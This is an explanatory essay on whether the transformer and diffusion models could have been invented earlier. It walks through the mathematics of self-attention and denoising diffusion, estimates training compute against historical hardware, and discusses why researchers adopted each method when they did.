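Self-attention applies the same kind of average within a single sentence. The network multiplies each token's list of numbers by three blocks of parameters to get a query, a key and a value. A token's query, compared with another token's key, determines how much of that other token's value it receives:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, and d is the length of each key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

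Suppose keys have length 4 and the query for "themselves" in the sentence "dogs groom themselves" is (2, 0, 0, 0). These numbers are invented, and a real network produces its own using parameters it learns.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| groom | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| themselves | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (4, 4) |

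The new list for "themselves" is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (4, 4), or about (7.6, 1.9). Most of it comes from "dogs", the word that "themselves" refers to.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of queries and keys vary randomly with a spread of 1, their dot product has a spread of √d, which is 8 for the keys of length 64 that Vaswani and colleagues used. When two scores differ by 8, one weight is about 3,000 times the other. Without the division, one token would therefore take almost all the weight and the gradient would be close to zero.

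The rows of this calculation don't depend on one another, so a GPU can work out the new lists for all 30 tokens of a sentence with a few large matrix multiplications, while an LSTM layer needs 30 steps in order. Information also travels between any two tokens in one step, however far apart they are. The transformer and the LSTM differ less in total arithmetic. For n tokens with D numbers each, the attention average takes on the order of n² × D operations, against n × D² for a recurrent layer, so it takes relatively little computation for short sentences. But the transformer also has to compute the queries, keys and values and run an ordinary two-layer network on every token, and the work for these steps grows with n × D² too. The transformer saves time mainly by reducing how long the chip sits idle.

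The complete network has six layers to process the original sentence and six to write the translation. Each layer uses eight sets of queries, keys and values, called heads, because a version with one head scored 0.9 BLEU points lower. Plain attention would give the same result for any word order, so the team added numbers that mark each token's position. During training, the decoder processes the whole correct translation at once, with a mask that removes later tokens from each average. After training, the network still writes translations one token at a time.

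### Where the parts came from

Attention had replaced recurrence in a smaller task a year earlier. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The network aligns the words of the two sentences by attention, compares each word with its aligned counterpart and adds up the comparisons. This version ignores word order. With 382,000 parameters, it got 86.3% of the test pairs right, the same as an LSTM-based model with 3.4 million. Adding attention within each sentence raised the score to 86.8%. The group noted that the method needs about as much arithmetic as an LSTM but can process all the words in parallel.

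Training took 50 million steps of four sentence pairs each on one machine. A layer-by-layer count, assuming pairs of about 25 words, gives roughly 8 × 10^15 FLOP, a sixtieth of AlexNet's total. In 1998, eight of Moravec's 500-MIPS computers could have done that in under a month. But the 550,000 labelled pairs date from 2015, and the network also started from word representations that other researchers had fitted to large amounts of text.

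A much older precursor is Jürgen Schmidhuber's technical report of March 1991, "Learning to control fast-weight memories", whose subtitle calls the method an alternative to recurrent nets. One network processes a sequence and, at each step, changes the parameters of a second network. In the version closest to attention, it produces a key k and a value v and adds all the products of their entries to a table W. Multiplying the table by a query q gives

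W q = v_1 × (k_1 · q) + v_2 × (k_2 · q) + … + v_n × (k_n · q)

This is the attention formula without softmax and the division by √d. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, made the connection explicit for transformers that leave out softmax, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) cites the 1991 report on the same point. Schmidhuber had a stake in this history, but the algebra is easy to check. Softmax still matters, because it can pick out a single token from a long list, while items stored in the fixed-size W blur together as a sequence grows.

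Computing power did hold back the 1991 version. On Moravec's figures, AI researchers' machines ran at about 1 MIPS around 1990. Eight such machines could do 2 × 10^13 FLOP in a month, about a fifty-thousandth of what the smaller transformer of 2017 needed. Schmidhuber could test his method on toy problems but could not have shown that it worked well for translation.

A note on the first page of "Attention Is All You Need" records who contributed what. Jakob Uszkoreit, who had also worked on the 2016 attention network, proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and started the effort to test this. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first transformers. Noam Shazeer proposed dividing attention scores by √d, using several attention heads and marking positions without extra parameters, and Niki Parmar tested "countless model variants". Others spent long days on the software.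 By this account, the decisive step was dropping recurrence, which nearly everyone considered necessary, and making the result work took a lot of trial and error.

The team also relied on recent techniques for training deep networks. They put a residual connection around every attention step and every two-layer network, followed by layer normalization, a 2016 method related to batch normalization. They trained with Adam, a 2014 method that adapts the step size for each parameter. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to limit overfitting, raised the translation score by 1.2 BLEU points. Someone who thought of removing recurrence in 2010 would have lacked most of these techniques. In 2016 and 2017, several other groups were also trying to avoid sequential computation, using convolutional layers.

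### The compute bill

Vaswani and colleagues trained on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. Their base model, with 65 million parameters, took 100,000 steps and about 12 hours. The large model, with 213 million, took 300,000 steps and 3.5 days. They estimated the compute by multiplying the time by the number of chips and by 9.5 trillion FLOP per second:

43,200 seconds × 8 × 9.5 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP

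The same method gives 2.3 × 10^19 for the large model. But 9.5 trillion is close to the P100's peak speed, so counting operations gives a lower figure. Each training step covered about 25,000 tokens of English and 25,000 of German, and each pair of tokens, one from either side, uses every parameter about once. At two operations per parameter, multiplied by three to include the backward pass, the base model needed

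6 × 65 million × 25,000 × 100,000 = 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP

This is 30% of the team's estimate, a normal share of peak speed. The same count gives 9.6 × 10^18 for the large model.

Eight GTX 580s running at 30% of their peak would deliver 3.8 × 10^12 FLOP per second. At that rate, based on the operation count, the base model would have taken three days to train and the large one 29. Using 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP for the base model instead gives ten days, but that figure already includes idle time, so the estimate allows for it twice. Both models fit the university budget of eight consumer cards for a month at the end of 2010, a lag of six to seven years. On the same assumptions as for AlexNet, the large laboratory's thousand ordinary processors could have trained the base model in a month by about 2001.

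Memory was a tighter limit. Each parameter takes four bytes, and Adam needs the same space again for the gradient and for each of two running averages, so the base model's 65 million parameters take up about 1 gigabyte on every card. The decoder produces a score for each of 37,000 possible tokens at every position. With an eighth of the batch on each card, these scores take another 0.46 gigabytes. Together, the two would fill the 1.5 gigabytes of a standard GTX 580 before the card had stored any layer's output for the backward pass. A programmer could have split each batch into smaller portions and added up their gradients, which takes the same arithmetic but more effort and somewhat more time.

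"Attention Is All You Need" also reports a smaller transformer, with 28 million parameters, which needed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP to train, slightly less than AlexNet. It scored 1.3 BLEU points below the base model on the sentences used for tuning. The same loss on the final test would have left it about level with the best earlier single system. The enabling compute was therefore probably below 10^18 FLOP. Eight graphics cards a tenth as fast as the GTX 580 could have trained the smaller model in two weeks, and the best cards of late 2006 were faster than that. The lag could be as long as ten years, counting from the release of Nvidia's programming tools in 2007.

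Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds up all the training runs in the transformer paper, including the ablations, and puts the development compute at 4 × 10^19 FLOP, forty times the base model's count. Eight GTX 580s would have needed four months for that, and a company with a thousand of them about a day. Barnett warns that his method misses unpublished failures, but a group with less compute could have run fewer and smaller experiments.

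Earlier work on recurrent systems contributed too. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) compared several hundred designs at Google using more than 250,000 GPU hours, which would have taken eight GPUs three and a half years. Vaswani and colleagues cite this work for the finding that plain dot products do badly with long keys, which led them to divide by √d. A university group could have found that out with less computing, but in 2010 nobody had a comparison like this to show which designs worked.

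Researchers soon learned to use the hardware better. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Edunov and colleagues matched the 2017 accuracy on English-to-German translation with under five hours of training on eight GPUs, by using less precise arithmetic and larger batches.

### Google's recurrent system as a comparison

The transformer needed less compute than the recurrent systems it replaced. The table shows the English-to-German translation results that Vaswani and colleagues reported. They calculated all the compute figures by multiplying time by chip speed, so the figures also reflect how fully each design used its chips.

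| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system, 2016 | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| The same, eight networks combined | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10^20 |
| Facebook's convolutional system, 2017 | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The base transformer outperformed Google's recurrent system with a seventh of the compute. It also outperformed eight such networks combined, with less than a fiftieth of their compute. The second ratio overstates the transformer's advantage because combining networks is an inefficient way to use compute.

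For English-to-French, Wu and colleagues trained their basic recurrent network for about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 GPUs. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that this took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, six times as much as their large transformer used for the same task, and the transformer scored about two BLEU points higher. Eight GTX 580s working as efficiently as the K80s would have needed more than four months to train the recurrent network. The transformer, though the newer design, could therefore have run on older hardware than the recurrent network needed.

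### How the advantage grows with compute

The translation comparison covers only one scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on web text to see how the difference changes with scale. They posted the paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in November 2025 and have since revised its figures.

Their networks predict the next token of a text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A network that guesses evenly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary has a loss of 10.8. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable, and the group put that floor at 1.9. They then fitted a curve to the best loss L that each design reached with compute C:

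L − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

The transformer has A = 86.2 and an exponent of a = 0.093, compared with A = 39.7 and a = 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute grows.

They measure the difference by the compute-equivalent gain f(C). If the LSTM reaches some loss with compute C, the transformer reaches the same loss with C / f(C). Setting the two curves equal and solving gives

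f(C) = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28

The gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so the transformer is a scale-dependent improvement. The two exponents would be equal and f would be constant for a method whose gain does not depend on scale, such as a better activation function (the simple function a network applies to each number between multiplications).

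Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needs 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much as the transformer to reach a stricter threshold of 4.4. (The rounded coefficients above give about 7 and 24.) Extending the curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives about a 77-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 60 and of 20 to 50 for roughly that scale.

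The figure of 77 depends heavily on the exponents. The formula reaches it at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, 5,000 times the compute where the fitted range begins. If the curves agree at 10^16 FLOP, making the difference between the exponents a quarter smaller or larger changes the gain at 5 × 10^19 FLOP to roughly 40 or 140.

### Is the single-layer LSTM a fair rival?

Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with a one-layer LSTM. They justify using one layer by citing earlier work in which one-layer LSTMs did well at about 10 million parameters. A two-layer version, which they ran as a check, did worse at every size and improved more slowly with compute. They also tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) separately for each design, and left out the usual dropout because it hurt the LSTM.

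This makes the baseline reasonable for small models but weak for the extrapolation, because nobody used a one-layer LSTM at the largest scales of 2017. Wu and colleagues found that their encoder and decoder had to be deep to translate well. Plain stacks of LSTM layers worked well up to four layers and very poorly beyond eight, so they used residual connections to make their eight-layer networks trainable. Their system, built at Google, also had attention. The scaling experiment compares the transformer with an LSTM that lacks the improvements engineers would have added at larger scales. The estimate of 77 is therefore probably too high for the transformer's advantage over the best recurrent systems of the time. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM's scaling, since few people have studied it.

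Several results from 2018 to 2020 support that doubt. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Mia Chen and colleagues at Google reported that a recurrent translation system slightly outscored the transformer once it had the transformer's other ingredients, including several attention heads and layer normalization. In *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019), Stephen Merity trained an LSTM with one attention head on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. It came close to the transformers of the time after less than a day on one GPU. In *A Comparison of LSTM and BERT for Small Corpus* (2020), Aysu Ezen-Can found that a simple LSTM classified chatbot requests more accurately than a large pre-trained transformer when both learned the task from few examples.

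The transformer paper contains a similar result. A transformer trained on only 40,000 sentences to parse grammar scored 91.3, above a well-known 2006 parser (90.4) but below a recurrent network designed for the task (91.7). Recurrent networks could keep up on small datasets, especially with attention added. None of these results shows that a pure LSTM keeps up as compute grows, and in a 2021 study of speech models, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol also found that transformers improve faster with scale.

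### Late or on time?

The scaling experiment supports the view that the transformer was late, because its advantage over the LSTM already existed at very small scale. On the fitted curves, the LSTM needs about 8 × 10^15 FLOP to reach a loss of 5.3, and the transformer needs about 10^15. Eight of Moravec's 1998 computers could have finished the LSTM run in about three weeks and the transformer run in three days. An eightfold gain equals six years of hardware progress at a doubling every two years. Most of the later refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave less than a twofold gain each, and researchers still noticed and adopted them.

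But the comparison would have looked much less impressive to a researcher in 1998. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 0.5%, so both networks would have been of little use. The factor of 7.9 is also for a modern transformer with refinements from after 2017. In individual training runs, rather than fitted curves, the modern transformer is 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM and 2.7 times as efficient as a 2017-style transformer. The 2017 style would then have been only about twice as efficient as the LSTM, and a poor choice of learning rate could easily have hidden that. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that scale-dependent improvements are hard to recognise before someone commits substantial compute.

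*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum essay by a self-described non-expert, describes a similar pattern in a later discovery, that developers until 2022 had trained language models on too little text for the models' size. The essay suggests that this mistake wasted little while training runs were small, and that researchers found it soon after it became expensive. By analogy, recurrence became a serious burden only when systems like Google's needed 96 GPUs, and the transformer replaced it within a year.

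Scale dependence explains why nobody recognised the transformer's advantage in 1998, but it doesn't explain the delay after 2010 as well. By then eight consumer cards could deliver 10^18 FLOP in three days. At that scale the fitted gain is about 26, and the base transformer of 2017, trained with about that much compute, beat every earlier translation system. The advantage could therefore have been seen by around 2010, or a few years earlier with a smaller model, which still leaves most of the lag. For the first four years after 2010, translation models did not have attention, and neural translation was not yet competitive with phrase tables. For the remaining three years, researchers had both attention and enough compute, but almost all of them kept using attention on top of a recurrent network.

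## Diffusion models, 2015 to 2020

Diffusion models are the method behind most programs that turn a written description into a picture, including DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture remains. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, but its pictures did not rival those of the best competing systems until Ho, Jain and Abbeel revised it in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). The design was in print for those five years, whereas the transformer's delay came before anyone had proposed its design. The graphics cards on sale in 2015 could have trained the 2020 version.

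### Adding noise and removing it

Training begins with ordinary pictures. Ho and colleagues scale every pixel to a value between −1 and 1 and then blur the picture with random noise over 1,000 steps. Step t changes a pixel as follows:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) × x_(t−1) + √β_t × z

Here z is a random number drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. The number β_t sets the step size and rises evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. The factor on x_(t−1) shrinks the pixel's value slightly at each step, which stops the values from growing as noise builds up.

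Many small doses of noise add up to one larger dose, so the computer can skip directly to any step:

x_t = √ā_t × x_0 + √(1 − ā_t) × ε

In this formula x_0 is the original pixel, ε is a single random draw, and ā_t is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. After 1,000 steps, √ā_t is 0.006, so almost none of the picture is left.

The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and its task is to work out which noise went in. Its output is a guess ε̂ for every pixel, and the simplified training loss is the average squared error of that guess:

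L = average of (ε − ε̂(x_t, t))²

Training a diffusion model takes one forward and one backward pass per example, as training an image classifier does, because each example needs only one noisy image at one randomly chosen step.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and works backwards with

x_(t−1) = (x_t − β_t / √(1 − ā_t) × ε̂) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t × z

The fresh noise z at the end is part of the method. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues relied on a 1949 result by the mathematician William Feller, which implies that the reverse of a small enough noise step also follows a bell curve. The network therefore only has to find the centre of that curve, and the program draws a random value around it.

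Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6, a light grey, and the computer skips to step 250. On the 2020 schedule, √ā_250 is 0.724 and √(1 − ā_250) is 0.690. If the random draw ε is −0.5, the noisy pixel is 0.724 × 0.6 + 0.690 × (−0.5) = 0.0894, close to middle grey. If the network predicts −0.4 for ε, this pixel adds (−0.5 + 0.4)² = 0.01 to the loss.

A program generating an image would use the guess at this point to take one step back. With β_250 = 0.00506, the new centre is (0.0894 + 0.00506 / 0.690 × 0.4) / 0.9975 = 0.0926. If z is 0.3, the pixel becomes 0.0926 + 0.071 × 0.3 = 0.114. The network's correction was only 0.003, much smaller than the random part, but over hundreds of steps the random parts largely cancel and the corrections accumulate.

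Generation takes many steps because the program can't reliably recover the original pixel from a very noisy image in one go. At step 250, solving the forward formula for x_0 gives (0.0894 + 0.690 × 0.4) / 0.724 = 0.50, not far from the original 0.6. At step 1,000, the same calculation divides by 0.006, which turns an error of 0.1 in the guessed noise into an error of about 16, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1.

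### An older result about noise

Guessing the noise is closely related to estimating a picture's score, a problem that statisticians had studied for years. The score lists how quickly the logarithm of the picture's probability rises as each pixel gets brighter. A program that can calculate the score can start from a random picture and repeatedly move towards more probable ones, adding a little noise each time so that it does not always end at the same picture. Physicists call this Langevin dynamics.

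Nobody knows the true probability of a photograph, but the score of a noisy pixel is easy to calculate if the original is known. It equals −ε / √(1 − ā_t), or 0.5 / 0.690 = 0.72 in the example. The positive sign means a brighter pixel would be more probable. In 2011 Pascal Vincent proved that a network trained to remove noise learns the correct score of the noisy pictures without being given their probabilities. Researchers call this training method denoising score matching.

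Vincent's result contained much of the mathematics of the 2020 method, but the networks he studied, denoising autoencoders, served mainly to prepare other networks for classification. *Perspectives on diffusion* (2023) points out that they usually handled noise of a single strength. A diffusion model has to handle every strength from faint to overwhelming, and receives the strength as an extra input.

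### The 2015 version

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with a side interest in the physics of systems out of balance, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. His group developed diffusion models from that physics, without using score matching. They trained their networks to maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, which is the probability that the finished model gives to real pictures it has not seen.

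Their image network applied convolutions at several scales and predicted both the centre and the spread of each backward step. The group tested the method on simple patterns, handwritten digits, the small CIFAR-10 photographs, pictures of tree bark, and artificial images of overlapping circles. On the circles, the model reached a likelihood of 1.489 bits per pixel, beating the previous best of 1.244. On handwritten digits it scored 317 bits, slightly behind the 325 of a generative adversarial network (GAN).

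GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014, were the main rival. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into a picture, while a second tries to tell the generated pictures from real ones, and each learns from the other's mistakes. The trained generator needs only one forward pass per picture, compared with 1,000 for the diffusion model. But GANs are difficult to train, and a generator can end up producing a narrow range of pictures, such as only dogs after training on many kinds of animals.

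The first pictures from the 2015 model were barely recognisable. "You'd squint and be like, 'I think that colored blob looks like a truck,'" Sohl-Dickstein recalled in Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023). Still, *Diffusion Without Tears*, an introduction to the subject by the investment firm Bain Capital Ventures, calls them impressive for 2015.

### Image quality from 2015 to 2022

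Likelihood turned out to be a poor guide to how good pictures look, and in 2017 Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed a different measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A computer feeds the real and the generated pictures, usually 50,000 of the latter, through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. It records 2,048 numbers for each picture from one of the network's last layers. These numbers respond to shapes and textures more than to exact pixel values. For each set of pictures the computer then calculates the average m of these numbers and a table C of how they vary together:

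FID = |m_1 − m_2|² + trace(C_1 + C_2 − 2(C_1 C_2)^½)

The trace is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. With only one number per picture, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. Two identical sets score 0, and lower is better. FID falls when pictures look more realistic or are more varied, so a GAN that draws only dogs gets a worse score for its lack of variety.

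The table follows the method's results against a GAN of about the same date.

| Year | Model | Test | Result | Rival GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues | Likelihood on digits (higher is better) | 317 bits | 325 bits |
| 2019 | Song and Ermon | FID on CIFAR-10 | 25.32 | 21.7 (SNGAN, 2018) |
| 2020 | Ho and colleagues | FID on CIFAR-10 | 3.17 | 3.26 (StyleGAN2 with ADA) |
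| 2021 | Dhariwal and Nichol | FID on ImageNet at 256 × 256 | 4.59 | 6.95 (BigGAN-deep, 2018) |

The 2019 result came from a separate line of work. Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his supervisor Stefano Ermon built on score matching. According to notes on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* (2026), Ermon came to the subject because he found GANs unstable and limited. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* identified why generating pictures from a learned score had worked badly. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. A program that starts from random pixels begins outside that part, where the score is undefined or rests on too few examples. Adding noise spreads the photographs through the whole space, so Song and Ermon trained one network on several noise levels and generated pictures by going from the strongest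 level to the weakest.

Song and Ermon had reinvented much of diffusion without knowing it. Song told Quanta Magazine that he was "not aware of diffusion models at all" until Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after their 2019 paper came out. *Diffusion Models* (2022), a survey, treats their work and Sohl-Dickstein's as formulations of one approach, along with a later continuous-time version. *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the variants as the same method with different targets for the network to predict.

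Jonathan Ho and his colleagues at Berkeley combined the two lines in June 2020. Their model's FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10 narrowly beat the 3.26 that Nvidia researchers reported the same month for an improved GAN, although that GAN reached 2.67 when it also received the category of each picture. The 2020 diffusion models still trailed GANs on larger pictures, contrary to Quanta Magazine's description of them as matching or surpassing all competitors. On 256 × 256 photographs of churches, the Berkeley model scored 7.89, worse than the best GAN's 3.86. On cats, the scores were 19.75 and 6.93.

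Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI closed that gap in 2021 with a larger network and classifier guidance, in which a separate image classifier steers each step towards a chosen category. Their paper was titled "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis".

### What the 2020 training run would have cost earlier

Ho and colleagues trained their 35.7-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network for 800,000 steps, using 128 images in each. The run took 10.6 hours on a TPU v3-8, a Google cloud machine that they describe as similar to eight Nvidia V100 GPUs. Eight V100s working at a third of their peak speed would perform 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP in that time.

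Counting the operations gives a higher figure. By a layer-by-layer count, one forward pass through the network takes about 6.1 billion multiply-add pairs, so the whole run needed

6.1 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 128 × 800,000 = 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP

The difference is probably due to the TPU's arithmetic, which is faster and less precise than the V100's standard mode. The count is safer to use for dating, and it puts the run slightly above the 34-layer residual network of 2015.

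In June 2015, three months after Sohl-Dickstein's group posted their paper, Nvidia released the GTX 980 Ti at $649, with a peak speed of 5.6 trillion FLOP per second. Running at a third of peak, one card would have finished the 2020 run in 23 days, and eight cards, costing about $5,200, would have finished it in three. The GTX 1080, released in May 2016 at $599, had a peak speed of 8.9 trillion FLOP per second. Also at a third of peak, one card would have taken 15 days, and eight would have taken less than two.

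If a card lasts three years, the run would have used up about $14 of its purchase price in 2015 and $8 in 2016. Electricity at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour would have added about $17 and $8. A doctoral student with a single gaming computer could have afforded the run.

A university group could have afforded the training computation by the end of 2010, when eight GTX 580s running at a third of their peak speed would have finished it in ten days. On that budget the lag is nine and a half years, and the method was unpublished for roughly the first four. Memory would have been tight in 2010, because the parameters and the numbers that training stores for each of them take up 0.7 gigabytes, almost half of what a standard GTX 580 had. The cards of 2015 had 6 gigabytes.

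These figures cover one successful run. Ho and colleagues did not report their development compute, but they describe a modest search. They tried four dropout rates and three kinds of noise schedule, compared two training procedures, and chose the learning rate and batch size without systematically comparing alternatives. Eight GTX 980 Tis could have completed ten full runs a month, so a group in 2015 could have done a search of about this size within a few months.

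### What changed between 2015 and 2020

Hardware was not the obstacle for small images, so something in the method must explain the improvement from barely recognizable objects to an FID of 3.17. Ho and colleagues changed several things at once, and their ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the effects of some of them.

| Network predicts | Training loss | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Centre and spread of the previous step | Likelihood bound | 23.69 |
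| Centre only, with fixed spread | Likelihood bound | 13.22 |
| Noise, with fixed spread | Likelihood bound | 13.51 |
| Noise, with fixed spread | Simplified loss | 3.17 |

Predicting the noise instead of the centre made little difference on its own (13.51 against 13.22). The large gain came from combining it with the simplified loss. A network that predicted the centre with a similar unweighted loss was unstable and produced poor pictures. Keeping the spread fixed also helped. The 2015 model had learned it, as in the table's first row.

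The simplified loss differs from the likelihood bound only in giving every noise level a weight of 1. The exact bound weights the squared error in the predicted noise at step t by β_t / (2(1 − β_t)(1 − ā_t)), if the spread is fixed at √β_t. This weight is 0.27 at step 2 and 0.0053 at step 250. Training on the bound therefore puts about fifty times as much weight on removing noise too faint to see as on the middle steps, where the network has to determine what the picture shows.

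The 2015 group could pursue a sensible goal, high likelihood, and still not produce good pictures, because likelihood measures how well a model predicts the exact value of every pixel. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the information their model needed to reproduce a picture exactly described details that people cannot perceive. Training with the simplified loss produced far better pictures than training with the variational bound, but slightly worse likelihoods, at 3.75 bits per colour value against 3.70. A group that judged its models by likelihood, as most did in 2015, would have rejected the simplified loss.

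The network may have mattered even more, though the 2020 ablation did not test it. The model in the second row of the table, with an FID of 13.22, combines the 2020 network with a loss close to the one from 2015. It beats Song and Ermon's 25.32 and the 14.73 of BigGAN, which was a much larger effort than SNGAN and also used category labels. No FID exists for the original 2015 model, but its pictures were hard to make out and would presumably have scored far worse than 13. If so, most of the improvement up to that point must have come from the network and its settings, and the new loss accounted for the rest.

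Ho's network was a U-Net, a design that Olaf Ronneberger and colleagues published in May 2015 for outlining structures in medical images. A U-Net shrinks the picture in stages to capture the overall layout, then enlarges it again, with direct connections that carry fine detail from each shrinking stage to the matching enlarging stage. Ho's version also had residual connections and self-attention at one stage, and it marked the step number with the transformer's method for marking positions. It normalised its internal numbers with a method from 2018, but only because that made the code simpler than an earlier alternative.

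Every important part except self-attention had therefore been published by the end of 2016. How much self-attention contributed is uncertain. Dhariwal and Nichol later found that using it at three stages instead of one lowered an FID of about 15 by less than a point, but they did not test removing it altogether.

In 2022 Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia tested the parts of the recipe more thoroughly. They started from a strong existing model with an FID of 3.01 on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adjustments to the training settings lowered the FID to 2.51, and redistributing the network's capacity lowered it to 2.31. Rescaling the network's inputs and outputs had almost no effect (2.29), but changing which noise levels training emphasised brought it to 2.05. Adding altered copies of the training pictures brought it to 1.97. The results agree with the 2020 ablation that the weighting of noise levels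 matters, but about half of the gain came from adjusting the training settings, which any group with enough patience and a few graphics cards could have done.

No ablation isolates the effect of the link to score matching, but Ho and colleagues say it guided them to predict the noise and drop the weighting from the loss. Song and Ermon had already weighted their noise levels in a similar way. Making the connection required combining two groups' work, but no computing power.

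### Why few people followed the 2015 paper

People did read the 2015 paper. Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher who attended the conference where the group presented it, called it one of his favourites there and summarised it in *Unsupervised Learning by Inverting Diffusion Processes* (Huszar, 2015). The group also released their code. Sohl-Dickstein was still presenting the method two years later, in slides for a workshop in Japan titled *Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2017).

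At first, hardly anyone built on Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's 2015 paper on diffusion models. "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting," he told Quanta Magazine. According to the article, this was because the pictures looked worse than those from GANs and took much too long to generate. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, remembered "so much excitement" about GANs in the same period.

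Researchers who compared GANs and diffusion models in 2015 had good reason to choose GANs. Both methods were new and had obvious faults, but GANs made sharper pictures in a thousandth of the time. Researchers could not see how much each method would improve with work, and the work went into GANs. In 2018 Andrew Brock and colleagues at DeepMind trained BigGAN on between 128 and 512 TPU cores for one to two days. Even the smallest of these runs used about 36 times as many core-hours as the 2020 diffusion run on CIFAR-10, though BigGAN made larger pictures. Image-generation researchers clearly had the compute to try diffusion properly, but they used it on GANs, which already looked better.

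Ho told Quanta Magazine that he knew other researchers would take notice only if the model produced "great-looking samples". Interest had also begun to return by then. According to Song's list of publications, NeurIPS chose his 2019 paper for an oral presentation, which it gave only to the top 0.5%. These recollections all date from after diffusion's success and include none from people who tried the method and gave up, so the neglect may have had causes that nobody has recorded.

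### Whether slow generation made compute the obstacle after all

Generating pictures would have been slow, but probably not slow enough to explain the delay. The 2020 model needs 1,000 forward passes to make one picture. On a GTX 980 Ti running at a third of its peak speed, a CIFAR-10 picture would have taken 6.5 seconds, and eight cards would have needed 11 hours to make the 50,000 pictures for one FID measurement. That is about a sixth of the compute of the training run, and a researcher could have judged early attempts by looking at a few dozen pictures.

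The objection is stronger for larger pictures. Ho and colleagues' machine took 300 seconds to generate 128 pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, 35 times as long per picture as on CIFAR-10. A GTX 980 Ti would have taken about four minutes per picture, so eight of them would have needed more than two weeks to generate 50,000. Training on faces at this size took about two and a half days in 2020, which scales to 17 days on eight 2015 cards. Training on bedrooms took nearly 13 days, which scales to almost three months. So a university group in 2015 could have produced convincing faces but would have struggled to show that the method worked on varied scenes.

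A thousand passes also turned out to be unnecessary. In October 2020, four months after Ho's paper, Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Ermon published a way to run the backward steps 10 to 50 times faster, using networks already trained by Ho's method. Dhariwal and Nichol matched BigGAN-deep with as few as 25 passes, and Karras and colleagues needed only 35 for their FID of 1.97. The slowness that put people off in 2015 came largely from the first procedure anyone tried, and researchers greatly reduced it within months of taking an interest. Lai and colleagues note that researchers are still working to reduce the number of steps further.

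Diffusion models needed later hardware to reach the public. Dhariwal and Nichol's model for 256 × 256 pictures took roughly 960 days of V100 time, including its classifier. Eight GTX 980 Tis, cards from 2015, would have needed about eleven months to do the same work. Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released in August 2022, took about 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100, even though it saves compute by running the diffusion process on compressed pictures. Going by the chips' peak speeds, eight GTX 980 Tis would have taken more than seven years. A large company with a thousand of them could have trained it in about three weeks, or in one to two months if the A100's faster low-precision arithmetic is counted, but it would not have had a collection of captioned pictures on that scale to train on.

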